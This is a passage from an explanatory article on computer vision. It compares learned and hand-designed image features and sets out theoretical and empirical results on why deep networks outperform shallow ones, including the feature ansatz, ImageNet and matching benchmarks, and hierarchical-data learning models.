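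W<sup>T</sup>W ∝ (1/n) Σ<sub>p</sub> ∇f(h<sub>p</sub>) ∇f(h<sub>p</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

Here h<sub>p</sub> is the list of numbers that the layer receives for training image p, n is the number of images, and f is the network's output as a function of that list. The gradient is taken with respect to the layer's input, unlike the one in backpropagation, and measures how much the output changes when each input number changes slightly. The right-hand side is called the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.

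Multiplying both sides of the formula by a direction z, from the left and from the right, makes it easier to interpret. The left side becomes |Wz|², the squared strength of the layer's response to z. The right side becomes the average of (∇f · z)², which measures how sensitive the output is to a change along z. Under the formula, a layer therefore amplifies a direction more strongly the more that direction affects the output. Later versions raise the AGOP to a power, often ½.

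Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one with its first layer frozen at random weights. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained network made fewer errors on new faces. Its W<sup>T</sup>W had large values at the pixels where glasses appear. In four other face tasks, such as detecting smiles or neckties, the two sides of the formula had a correlation of at least 0.97 in the first layer.

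The AGOP also helped reveal an unintended feature in a network trained to detect lipstick. The network was 90.79% accurate, but both sides of the formula had large values around the eyes. When the researchers gave every test face the same lips, accuracy fell by 3.66%. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.22%. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlations because it tests the prediction by changing the input.

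*Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) extended the formula to convolutional layers by computing the gradients for each patch that a filter covers and adding up the results. The correlation was above 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and a 13-layer VGG network, both trained on ImageNet.

They also used the formula to learn features for a kernel classifier, which normally has none to train. Their program fits the classifier, computes the AGOP over patches, reweights the patches accordingly and repeats. On photographs of house numbers, this produced edge detectors without backpropagation, and the same detectors picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. The experiment suggests that edge detectors do not depend on one training algorithm. It is weaker evidence that they do not depend on architecture, because the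 kernel, like a convolutional network, processes images patch by patch. The features raised accuracy on the house numbers from 81.38% to 85.02%, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

Part of the correlation comes from simple algebra. If the rest of the network computes g from the layer's output, then f(h) = g(Wh) and ∇f = W<sup>T</sup>∇g. The AGOP is therefore

W<sup>T</sup> (average of ∇g ∇g<sup>T</sup>) W

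If the average in the middle is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the two sides match for any W, trained or not. One theorem by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, for very wide networks with random later layers, holds for arbitrary first-layer weights, so it cannot explain how training finds useful ones. Beaglehole and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that the correlations are higher after training than before. *Feature Learning as Alignment* points out that the earlier work did not explain where the correlation comes from.

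The formula can also fail. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give the counterexample relu(x<sub>1</sub>) + relu(x<sub>2</sub>). A network with two filters, (1, 0) and (0, 1), computes this function exactly, and its W<sup>T</sup>W is the identity matrix. The gradient is (1, 1) when both inputs are positive, (1, 0) or (0, 1) when only one is, and (0, 0) when neither is. If these four cases are equally common, the AGOP has ½ on its diagonal and ¼ elsewhere, and no positive power of that matrix is proportional to the identity. Tansley, Massart and Cartis also prove that for L-layer networks without nonlinearities, under certain training conditions, the correct power is 1/L, so the ½ applies only to two layers.

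*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) calls the AGOP formula "an educated guess" and derives a replacement that must hold once training has fully converged, provided that training also penalises large weights. On data constructed to separate the two formulas, the similarity to W<sup>T</sup>W was 0.994 for the replacement and below 0.068 for the AGOP. However, the replacement matches poorly for most of training, so it describes the finished features better than the process that produces them.

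Even where the AGOP formula holds, it doesn't determine the individual filters, or therefore what a particular unit responds to. Rotating a layer's filters into mixtures of one another leaves W<sup>T</sup>W unchanged, so many different sets of filters amplify the same directions by the same amounts.

### What people still design

Even with end-to-end training, people make many of the decisions that shape the features, starting with the architecture. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), a companion to the zip code paper, describes a network that was "highly constrained and specifically designed for the task". It argues that a network generalises well only if its architecture contains some prior knowledge about the problem, and advises designers to leave as few free weights as they can without losing too much computational power. Sharing a filter across positions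 builds in prior knowledge and reduces the number of free weights.

People also choose the training images and their labels. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to tell trucks from planes after adding a small star to the corner of every picture, gold for trucks and black for planes. The network relied on the star alone, so the choice of data had much the same effect as designing a star detector by hand.

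Augmentation, the use of altered copies of the training images, lets a designer specify which changes should not matter. SIFT's formula cancels rotation, whereas Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on shifted and reflected images to encourage tolerance of those changes. The right alterations still depend on the task. Reflection works for photographs of dogs but would be a poor choice for a zip code reader, because a mirrored 2 is not a valid digit.

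The loss determines the errors that backpropagation starts from. For classification, LeCun and Ranzato recommend cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct category. The error at each output is the predicted probability minus the target. If a network gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "wolf", the errors are −0.3 and 0.2, and the next step favours features that separate dogs from wolves. If the labels put all dogs in one category, separating the breeds lowers the loss only if it also helps to tell dogs from other things.

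## How much better are learned features, and where do designed ones still compete?

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, Krizhevsky and colleagues' convolutional network had a top-5 error of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry without one. On the 100,000 test images, that is about 9,800 fewer errors.

The runner-up was a strong version of the designed pipeline. According to ImageNet's results page, a University of Tokyo team, entered as ISI, computed Fisher vectors and a related encoding from four kinds of descriptor: SIFT, a colour version of SIFT, GIST and local binary patterns (LBP). GIST summarises the coarse layout of a scene, and LBP records which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it. According to ImageNet's later analysis, the network beat this system in nearly all categories, so a small group of easy categories doesn't explain the gap.

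The 16.4% figure averages the predictions of five networks. A single network had an error of 18.2% on the validation images, still far ahead of the runner-up. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained on cropped and mirrored copies of the images. Chatfield's *Return of the Devil* (2014) showed that such copies improve Fisher vectors too, but deep networks still kept a clear lead.

### Do the features work on other datasets?

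Zeiler and Fergus tested whether features learned from ImageNet were useful on three other image collections. They kept the first seven layers of their network fixed and trained only a new classifier on top for each collection. For the two Caltech collections, they also trained the whole network from random weights, using only the new images.

| Test | ImageNet features, new classifier | Same network from scratch | Best earlier method |
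|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 15 images per category | 83.8% | 22.8% | 73.2% |
| Caltech-101, 30 images per category | 86.5% | 46.5% | 84.3% |
| Caltech-256, 15 images per category | 65.7% | 9.0% | 40.5% |
| Caltech-256, 60 images per category | 74.2% | 38.8% | 55.2% |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 79.0% | Not tested | 82.2% |

On Caltech-256, the pretrained features needed only six images per category to beat the best earlier method, which had used 60. Zeiler and Fergus found 243 Caltech-256 images that were also in ImageNet, so before the test they removed these from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network.

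The first two columns of results come from the same architecture. At 60 images per category they differ by 35.4 points, because one network was also trained on 1.3 million labelled ImageNet images. The other trained on only about 15,000 images and scored 16.4 points lower than the earlier method. The results therefore show only that learned features did better when a very large labelled dataset of fairly similar images was available for training them.

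Designed features use outside images too. Zeiler and Fergus point out that Dalal and Triggs chose HOG's settings through experiments on photographs of pedestrians. But an ImageNet network can learn far more from its training images, because it has tens of millions of weights and HOG has only a handful of settings.

The Caltech-256 comparison also does not cleanly test learned features against designed ones, because the 55.2% result came from multipath sparse coding, which learns its filters from image patches without labels. Much of the 19-point gap is therefore between features learned with a huge labelled dataset and features learned without one.

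On PASCAL, the pretrained network scored lower on average than the leading method and beat it in only five of the 20 categories (bird, boat, cat, dog and sheep). It did worst on furniture, scoring 61.1% for sofas against the leading method's 73.4%. PASCAL photographs often show whole scenes with several objects, but the new classifier had to choose a single category for each image. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that a different loss function might have helped. The mix of categories may also have mattered, since ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog.

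### How much is due to learning, and how much to depth?

Unlike the Tokyo team's system, the 2012 network learned its features, and it also had many more layers. Systems with only one of these properties help to separate their effects.

In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) built networks with random filters and trained only the classifier that followed. With two stages and suitable nonlinearities and pooling, accuracy on Caltech-101 was almost 63%. Training the filters, first without labels and then with them, raised it to just over 65%. Two stages also did better than one.

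Random filters do so well partly because convolution and pooling turn them into crude stripe detectors. These are not very different from some designed features. Even a random filter responds more strongly to some stripe widths and directions than to others, and pooling makes the response less dependent on position.

The trained system of Jarrett and colleagues also shows that a convolutional network trained on Caltech-101 alone can score higher than the 46.5% in the table above. That figure comes from Zeiler and Fergus's network, which they designed for a dataset more than a hundred times larger.

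Learned filters matter more when there is more training data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Chizat and colleagues tested a "lazy" network, whose random features stay nearly fixed during training. It did far worse than the ordinary version, though partly because the lazy network was hard to train.

Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and Honglak Lee (2011) tested features learned in a single layer. They ran k-means directly on small patches of pixels, instead of on SIFT descriptors, and used the cluster centres as filters. They then pooled the filter responses over large regions of the image and passed them to a classifier. With 4,000 learned features, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.6%. *Feature Engineering is Not Dead* (Sen, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as a benchmark for its own designed features.

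Scattering networks have the opposite combination, with several layers but no learned filters. Their filters are wavelets, which are short wave patterns, each with a fixed direction and width. For an image x, a first wavelet ψ<sub>1</sub>, a second wavelet ψ<sub>2</sub> and an averaging filter φ, the network computes

first order: |x ∗ ψ<sub>1</sub>| ∗ φ

second order: | |x ∗ ψ<sub>1</sub>| ∗ ψ<sub>2</sub> | ∗ φ

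where ∗ stands for convolution. The averaging makes the features tolerant of small shifts, but it also discards information. Suppose the first wavelet's responses along a row have the sizes 4, 4, 4, 4 in one texture and 8, 0, 8, 0 in another. Both average to 4, so the first-order features are identical. If the second filter takes the difference between neighbours, the sizes of its responses are 0, 0, 0 for the first texture and 8, 8, 8 for the second. These average to 0 and 8, so the second layer separates the two textures without any training.

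The following results are all for CIFAR-10:

| System | Feature layers | Source of the filters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues, designed features | One | Formulas | 64.8% |
| Coates, Ng and Lee | One | K-means, without labels | 79.6% |
| Scattering network | Several | Formulas | 82.3% |
| Ordinary network of Chizat and colleagues | Several | Training with labels | 89.7% |

Learning and depth each give a large improvement over the single designed layer, and the system with both does best. The table can't show exactly how much each contributes because the systems also differ in other ways. For example, the designed features in the first row describe an image with only 1,281 numbers, and the systems don't all use the same classifier.

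Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman tested the effect of depth more closely with deep Fisher networks, which stack Fisher vector encodings on top of ordinary SIFT features. These networks did significantly better than standard Fisher vectors and were competitive with convolutional networks while using less computation. Extra stages can therefore help even when the first-layer features stay fixed.

### Matching photographs of the same place

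Robots match photographs of the same place to work out where they are, and mapping software uses such matches to build three-dimensional models. SIFT was originally developed for this kind of matching, and designed features have stayed in use longer here than in classification.

*Deep learning reforms image matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares many methods on the same tests. One test, HPatches, has 116 sets of images, each with a reference image and five others that show the same scene from a different viewpoint or in different light. The program has to estimate how points in one image map onto another. An estimate counts as correct if it places the image's corners within three pixels of their true positions on average. In the Aachen test, the program has to work out where in a city a phone photograph was taken, using a model built from daytime pictures. It must find the camera's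 position to within 25 centimetres and its direction to within two degrees.

| Method | HPatches | Aachen, day | Aachen, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 49.1% | 79.1% | 24.6% |
| SuperPoint (learned) | 42.9% | 85.6% | 61.8% |
| ALIKED (learned) | 56.9% | 87.3% | 73.8% |
| SIFT with a learned match filter | 65.9% | 85.7% | 55.0% |
| ALIKED with a learned matcher | 65.9% | 89.9% | 76.4% |
| RoMa (learned throughout) | 82.8% | 88.1% | 71.7% |

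The match filter in the fourth row is NCMNet+, a neural network that takes all the proposed matches and rejects the likely errors. The matcher in the fifth row is LightGlue, which compares the two sets of keypoints jointly. RoMa matches the images densely, without keypoints.

SIFT beat SuperPoint on HPatches, but only under the simplest matching rule, which pairs each descriptor with its nearest neighbour in the other image. SuperPoint rose to 54.1% when Zhang and colleagues kept only mutual nearest neighbours, but they give no HPatches result for SIFT under that rule. With its learned filter, SIFT did as well as ALIKED and LightGlue, although RoMa did far better than both.

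SIFT was 8.2 points behind ALIKED in Aachen by day. At night it located about 47 of the 191 photographs, while ALIKED located about 141. SIFT's formula cancels uniform changes in lighting, but nightfall also changes the edges, because shadows hide some and street lamps create others. No simple formula cancels those changes, but a network can learn from examples which details tend to survive them.

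Some of SIFT's poor results come from the steps after the descriptor. On MegaDepth, a collection of tourist photographs of landmarks, Zhang and colleagues scored how accurately each method recovered the relative position of two cameras. Plain SIFT scored 3.4 out of 100. With the same SIFT matches and a better program for estimating the camera positions, the score rose to 23.4, and with NCMNet+ to 41.8. RoMa scored 62.8. The plain version also left out the ratio test, normally used with SIFT to discard a match when the second-best candidate is almost as close as the best, so its score makes SIFT look weaker than it usually is.

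The same survey shows that designed features don't always save time. On another benchmark, plain SIFT took 133.5 milliseconds per pair of images, while ALIKED with LightGlue took 45.8 milliseconds. These times include a step that repeatedly guesses the camera positions from random subsets of the matches, and this step needs more guesses when more matches are wrong. RoMa, the most accurate method on that benchmark, took almost a second.

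Designed features remain in use where hardware is limited. Zhang and colleagues describe ORB, a fast designed detector and descriptor, as widely used in industry. In *Cross-View Feature Matching*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider designed methods well suited to real-time work on limited hardware, but weak when a scene's appearance changes in complicated ways.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

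For a few years, designed features also had an advantage in training under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. Roughly, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, so a smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee. The factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 3,000 for ε = 8.

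The usual method of private training caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every weight's update. If the noise on each weight has a typical size of σ, the total noise over d weights has a length of about σ√d. Training 100 times as many weights makes the noise ten times as long, but the cap on each example's gradient stays the same. A classifier on fixed features has relatively few weights to train, so the noise does less damage. It also tends to need fewer training steps, each of which uses up some of the privacy budget.

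In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2021), Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh found that simple classifiers on scattering features beat networks trained end to end at moderate values of ε. They also showed that learned features could do better with much more private data, or if the features were learned from similar public images.

Better training methods then removed most of this advantage. Soham De and colleagues (2022) trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 alone and reached 81.4% at ε = 8, up from a previous best of 71.7%. That is a loose privacy guarantee, but in 2023 Xinyu Tang and colleagues showed that learned features could also do well under a strict one, raising the best result at ε = 1 from 60.6% to 72.3%. They first trained their network on synthetic images made by random processes, which contain nobody's private data, and then on the private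 photographs.

### Small datasets and limited computing power

Sen and colleagues recently made a case for designed features, combining HOG and LBP with permutation entropy, which measures how irregularly brightness rises and falls along a line or within a patch of the image. Each feature describes a known image property, so a user can tell what kind of information the classifier receives.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, these features reached 91.2%, only two or three points below the 93–94% that Sen and colleagues give for convolutional networks. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they reached 64.81%, whereas deep networks can exceed 95%. The clothing pictures show one item each in a fairly standard position, and outlines help a lot in telling a boot from a shirt. CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles vary much more in pose, background and lighting.

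Sen and colleagues also measured the computing resources their method needed on CIFAR-10, using only CPUs. They compared their method with MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, which they trained further on CIFAR-10.

| | Designed features | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing features for all images | 898 seconds | About 93 seconds |
| Training | 4,950 seconds | 23,054 seconds |
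| Accuracy | 64.81% | 92.43% |

The designed features took about a quarter of the total time. But almost all of the network's time went into training, and once trained, it computed its features nearly ten times as fast as the designed pipeline. The designed features therefore save time when someone has to train a new system, but not when a suitable trained network already exists. The comparison also leaves out MobileNetV2's original training on ImageNet.

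Combining both sets of features gave 93.10%, 0.67 points more than the network alone. Sen and colleagues take this as a sign that designed features add information the network misses. But they also changed the classifier and do not report how the new one performs on the network's features alone, so the source of the gain is uncertain.

A shortage of labels is a weaker reason to choose designed features than it used to be, because networks can learn useful features without them. *Patch-based Querying Identifies Structures of Interest in Electron Microscopy* (Vyncke, Nadisic and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on images of cells. A biologist marks a few examples of a structure, such as a mitochondrion, and the program ranks all the other patches by their similarity to the examples. To compare patches, it uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patch to 32 numbers and learns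 by trying to reconstruct the patch from them. Vyncke and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 125,000 patches of ordinary images and then on 108,000 unlabelled patches from the microscope data.

The learned descriptor outperformed HOG, LBP and SIFT on all seven combinations of structure and dataset tested. SIFT was the strongest of the designed methods. For vesicles, small sacs inside a cell, the learned descriptor had an average precision of 0.79 and SIFT had 0.71. An average precision of 1 would mean that every patch with a vesicle ranked above every patch without one.

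The test put the designed descriptors at a disadvantage, though. To give every method 32 numbers, Vyncke and colleagues cut the designed descriptors into blocks of neighbouring entries and replaced each block with its average. In a single 128-number SIFT descriptor, this would reduce the eight direction bins in each cell to two. The designed descriptors in the test had up to thousands of numbers, so the averaging could discard even more. The autoencoder had learned how to fit a patch into 32 numbers. The result shows that it makes better short descriptors than this averaging does, but full-length SIFT might have come closer to the autoencoder or even outperformed it.

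## What makes a network deep, and why do several stages help?

LeCun and Ranzato call a system deep if it has more than one stage of nonlinear feature transformation. Depth is the number of these stages. Zeiler and Fergus's ImageNet network has seven stages, not counting the classifier on top.

Under this definition, a network with a single hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) is shallow, even if it has a million units and learns all their weights. Its classifier works directly on the first set of features, so the network never builds features out of other features. Kernel classifiers are shallow too, because their only nonlinear stage is comparing an image with the training images. Decision trees also lack a hierarchy of features. A tree applies a series of tests in sequence, such as whether one pixel is brighter than 100 and then whether another is darker than 30, but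 every test is on the original input.

Depth doesn't require learning. Scattering networks, for example, are deep but use fixed filters. Counted literally, SIFT followed by visual words also has two nonlinear stages, so this hand-engineered pipeline is a borderline case of a deep network.

### Why the stages have to be nonlinear

Without a nonlinear step between them, any number of layers can do no more than one. Suppose the first layer adds up three neighbouring pixels and the second takes differences between the results:

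a<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> + x<sub>i+1</sub> + x<sub>i+2</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i+2</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

b<sub>i</sub> = −x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i+1</sub> + x<sub>i+3</sub> + x<sub>i+4</sub>

A single filter with the weights −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1 computes the same thing. The receptive field has grown from three pixels to five, but the two layers are still one linear filter. In general, for layers with weight matrices W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> and constants c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>,

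W<sub>2</sub>(W<sub>1</sub>x + c<sub>1</sub>) + c<sub>2</sub> = (W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>)x + (W<sub>2</sub>c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>)

which is again one matrix and one constant.

ReLU prevents this collapse. For two pixels that are each 0 or 1, relu(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + relu(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>) is 1 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match, so it detects an edge in either direction. No weighted sum can do this, because one that gave 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0) would give 2 for (1, 1).

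### Can a deep network manage with fewer units?

A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like if it has enough units. LeCun and Ranzato call this the "theoretician's dilemma" because it seems to leave no reason for depth. They answer that some functions need far fewer units when a network computes them in several stages.

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gives a simple example. It starts from the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. On that interval, two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

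m(x) = 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − ½)

Telgarsky's version has a third ReLU, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also includes, but it only sets the function to zero outside the interval. Since the output always lies between 0 and 1, it can serve as the input to another tent map:

| x | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(x) | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| m(m(x)) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

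A tent function has two straight pieces, and applying a second tent to its output gives four. Each further tent doubles the number, so ten tents, built from 20 ReLU units, produce a sawtooth with 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 pieces.

In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of ReLU units, and each unit bends the line at one point. The sawtooth has 1,023 bends, so the network needs at least 1,023 units. More generally, adding a function with p straight pieces to one with q gives at most p + q pieces, while feeding one into the other can give as many as p × q.

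Allowing a rough approximation doesn't help the shallow network much. Take 1,024 evenly spaced points with alternating labels, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and let a network predict 1 whenever its output is at least ½. The ten tents label every point correctly. Telgarsky proves that a function with t straight pieces mislabels at least a fraction (n − 4t)/(3n) of n such points. With one hidden layer of 100 units, the shallow network has at most 101 pieces, so it mislabels at least (1,024 − 404)/3,072, or about 20%, of the points.

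*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extends the result by comparing deep networks with somewhat shallower ones. For any whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2<sup>k</sup> units can approximate closely. With k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a network limited to 20 layers would need more than a million to approximate it closely. The theorem also covers convolutional networks with max pooling.

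These functions are unusual, though. The ten-tent sawtooth has a slope of 1,024, so moving x by less than a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. A function that distinguishes photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is unlikely to behave like that. Telgarsky also uses a counting argument to show that depth can't make most labellings easy to fit. If the number of points is sufficiently larger than the number of weights times the square of the number of layers, a network with a given architecture will misclassify at least a quarter of the points for nearly every random labelling, whatever its weights.

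The advantage of depth also depends on how we measure a network's size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures the size of the weights instead of the number of units, and finds that depth has little or no benefit for the sawtooth by this measure. Each tent needs weights large enough to stretch its input to twice the size before folding it. If we shrink every tent to a sixth of its height, the output stays below ½, where the next tent would fold it, so stacking the tents only gives a smaller copy of the first one.

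### Why parity is a misleading example

LeCun and Ranzato also illustrate the value of depth with parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. An XOR gate computes the parity of two bits. Seven XOR gates in three layers can compute the parity of eight bits. Four gates take the bits in pairs, two combine those results, and one gives the answer.

A two-layer circuit can compute the parity of eight bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even, by using AND gates to match particular patterns of zeros and ones and an OR gate to combine the results. It needs 128 AND gates, because 128 eight-bit strings have an odd number of ones and each needs its own gate. A gate that ignored even one bit would accept both an odd string and the even string that differs from it only in that bit. Each extra bit doubles the number of gates. According to Telgarsky, Johan Håstad proved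 in 1986 that shallow circuits of AND and OR gates need exponentially many gates even to approximate parity.

The result changes if the circuit may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Let t<sub>j</sub> be 1 if at least j of the eight bits are 1. Then

parity = t<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>2</sub> + t<sub>3</sub> − t<sub>4</sub> + t<sub>5</sub> − t<sub>6</sub> + t<sub>7</sub> − t<sub>8</sub>

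With three ones, this sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. One hidden layer of eight units therefore computes the parity of eight bits, and N units are enough for N bits. Parity is a good argument for depth in AND/OR circuits but not in neural networks, because their units compute weighted sums, as threshold gates do.

### Can a deep network learn from fewer examples?

The sawtooth results concern only whether suitable weights exist. Even when a small deep network can compute a function, learning that function from examples may be practically impossible. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial classification task, the Random Hierarchy Model, to study learning.

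The model generates each example by replacing its class with a short group of symbols, then replacing each of those symbols with another group, and so on for several levels. The network receives only the lowest-level symbols and has to predict the class from them. In an image, the class might correspond to a dog, the upper symbols to its head and body, and the lowest ones to edges.

The task has five settings: the number of classes n<sub>c</sub>, the number of different symbols v at each level, the size of each group s, the number of levels L, and the number of alternative groups m that can replace each symbol. Cagnetta and colleagues call these alternatives synonyms. They draw the replacement rules at random and then keep them fixed. No group can stand for two symbols, so the bottom row always determines the class.

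Suppose n<sub>c</sub> = v = m = 10, s = 2 and L = 3. One example might develop like this:

```
class                  6
top level         4         7
middle level    1   9     0   2
input          5 5 8 3   6 1 2 7
```

The model generates a string through one choice at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom, each among ten synonyms. This gives 10<sup>7</sup> strings per class and 10<sup>8</sup> in total. Every string of eight digits belongs to some class.

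Anyone who knew the rules could classify all the strings with three tables of 100 pairs. The first table replaces the eight input symbols with four, the second replaces those four with two, and the third gives the class. A deep network can perform the same steps in successive layers, but it has to learn the tables from strings and their classes, without seeing the intermediate symbols.

It can do so because synonyms have the same statistics. Suppose the pairs 5 5 and 0 8 are synonyms for the middle-level symbol 1. Swapping one for the other never changes the class, so at any position both pairs occur equally often in each class, apart from chance variation. Pairs with different meanings usually occur at different rates, because the random rules make some symbols more common in some classes than in others.

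Cagnetta and colleagues estimate how many examples it takes to notice these differences. Within one class, 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of choices lead to the first pair of the input, and there are 100 possible pairs. Each pair therefore results from about ten combinations, give or take √10, which is a variation of about 32%. A training set of P examples contains a given first pair in a given class about P/1,000 times. With P = 10,000 that is ten times, and the sampling error is also about 32%. The real differences therefore start to stand out from the noise at around 10,000 examples. In general, the number is

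P ≈ n<sub>c</sub> m<sup>L</sup>

### What the experiments measured

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and counted the examples needed to reduce the test error to a tenth of that from random guessing. This number closely followed n<sub>c</sub>m<sup>L</sup> across different numbers of symbols and levels. Deep fully connected networks behaved similarly, so weight sharing doesn't explain the result.

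They also swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed. In the trained networks, swapping the lowest-level synonyms hardly changed the activations from the second layer on, and swapping synonyms one level higher hardly changed them from the third layer on. The networks became insensitive to these swaps at the same training set size at which they became accurate. In this task, at least, the layers build the hierarchy one level at a time.

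There is less evidence on shallow networks. Cagnetta and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer, but only on tasks with two levels and pairs of symbols. These networks needed to train on a substantial and constant fraction of the possible strings. With ten symbols, such a task has 10,000 strings, and the formula for deep networks gives 1,000 examples. The shallow networks also had an easier target, an error rate 70% as high as random guessing. With ten classes, that is 63%, while the deep networks had to get below 9%. If the same trend holds for three levels, a shallow network would need a sizeable fraction of the 100 million strings, while a deep one would need about 10,000 examples.

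Depth alone was not enough. Deep networks in the lazy regime, where features stay nearly fixed, also needed exponentially more examples as the strings got longer. In another experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules under which every group of symbols was equally common in every class. Ordinary deep networks then performed close to chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all the strings. Parity is the simplest task of this kind, with two symbols, two classes and two synonyms. A network with one hidden layer can compute parity with few units, but gradient-based training can't learn it efficiently, because knowing only a few of the bits doesn't help predict the answer.

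### What has a proof

The formula n<sub>c</sub>m<sup>L</sup> came from experiments and an approximate calculation. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn these tasks from a number of examples that grows roughly as m<sup>L</sup>.

The method trains one layer at a time, starting at the input. The first layer learns to predict the class from the first group of symbols alone. Even the best prediction from this group is inaccurate, but it is the same for all synonyms, so the layer learns to give them nearly the same output. The next layer then learns in the same way, using these outputs as its symbols.

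The proof assumes that the designer knows the group size s and matches the network's layers to the tree. It also assumes that every group of symbols occurs often enough, that no group has two meanings, and that groups with different meanings lead to measurably different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues show that the assumptions very probably hold for one family of randomly drawn rules.

Even then, the theorem does not specify a factor that depends on the number of symbols and other settings, so it confirms how the requirement grows with L but not the figure of 10,000. It also doesn't cover end-to-end training. There is also no proof that shallow networks need exponentially many examples, which Ren and colleagues treat as a conjecture with experimental support.

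*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that a residual network trained one layer at a time learns all the labels in much deeper hierarchies, without any information about which labels are simple. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so that x becomes x + F(x). In these hierarchies, simple labels such as "curved line" depend directly on the input, and harder ones such as "leaf" are simple functions of easier labels.

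But the theorem requires every training example to come with all its labels, including the simple ones. The simple labels make learning much easier. Daniely points out that the final label could even be a cryptographic function, which would probably be impossible to learn from that label alone. An ImageNet photograph has only one label, so the theorem doesn't explain how a network trained on ImageNet learns to detect edges and textures without labels for them.

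### When does depth help?

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a general condition under which depth helps: each stage makes the next useful feature detectable with a simple statistic. They measure simplicity by degree, the number of quantities multiplied together, so x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> has degree 2.

Their example has two hidden stages. Suppose there are 100 inputs and ten hidden features, each a different sum of products of two inputs. The label depends on a sum of products of two hidden features, and this sum is a polynomial of degree 4 in the inputs. A method that fits the label in one step has to estimate a coefficient for each of the 4,421,275 possible terms of degree 4. With two stages, there are 5,050 coefficients for each of the ten hidden features and 55 for the second stage, or 50,555 in total.

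For d inputs and d<sup>ε</sup> hidden features, the number of training examples needed grows as d<sup>4</sup> for a classifier with a fixed kernel and as d<sup>2+ε</sup> for the staged method. For example, ε = ½ means ten hidden features for 100 inputs. The hidden features don't appear in the training data, so the staged method searches for features whose squares correlate with the label. If the correlation is too weak to detect, the method fails at the first stage. The networks in the Random Hierarchy Model failed for the same reason once their class statistics had been evened out.

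In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error fell at about the predicted number of examples. Dandi and colleagues present the recovery of the hidden features as a theorem, but Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), who study the same kind of target in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, treat it as a conjecture. The bounds they do prove require ε to be below ⅓, while the simulations used ½.

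All of this work assumes that the data has the right kind of hierarchy, and it is less certain that photographs do. Cagnetta and colleagues apply their formula to CIFAR-10. With L = 3 and between 5 and 15 synonyms, it estimates that roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples are needed, comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose these settings because they seemed reasonable, without measuring them in the photographs, and a range this wide is fairly easy to match.

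*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) tests this more directly with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A theory based on the same kind of hierarchy predicts a sudden transition during this process, and experiments on images and text found one. This supports the idea that natural images have a layered structure, but it doesn't show that a classifier's layers correspond to the levels of that structure.

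### What happens when a network loses layers?

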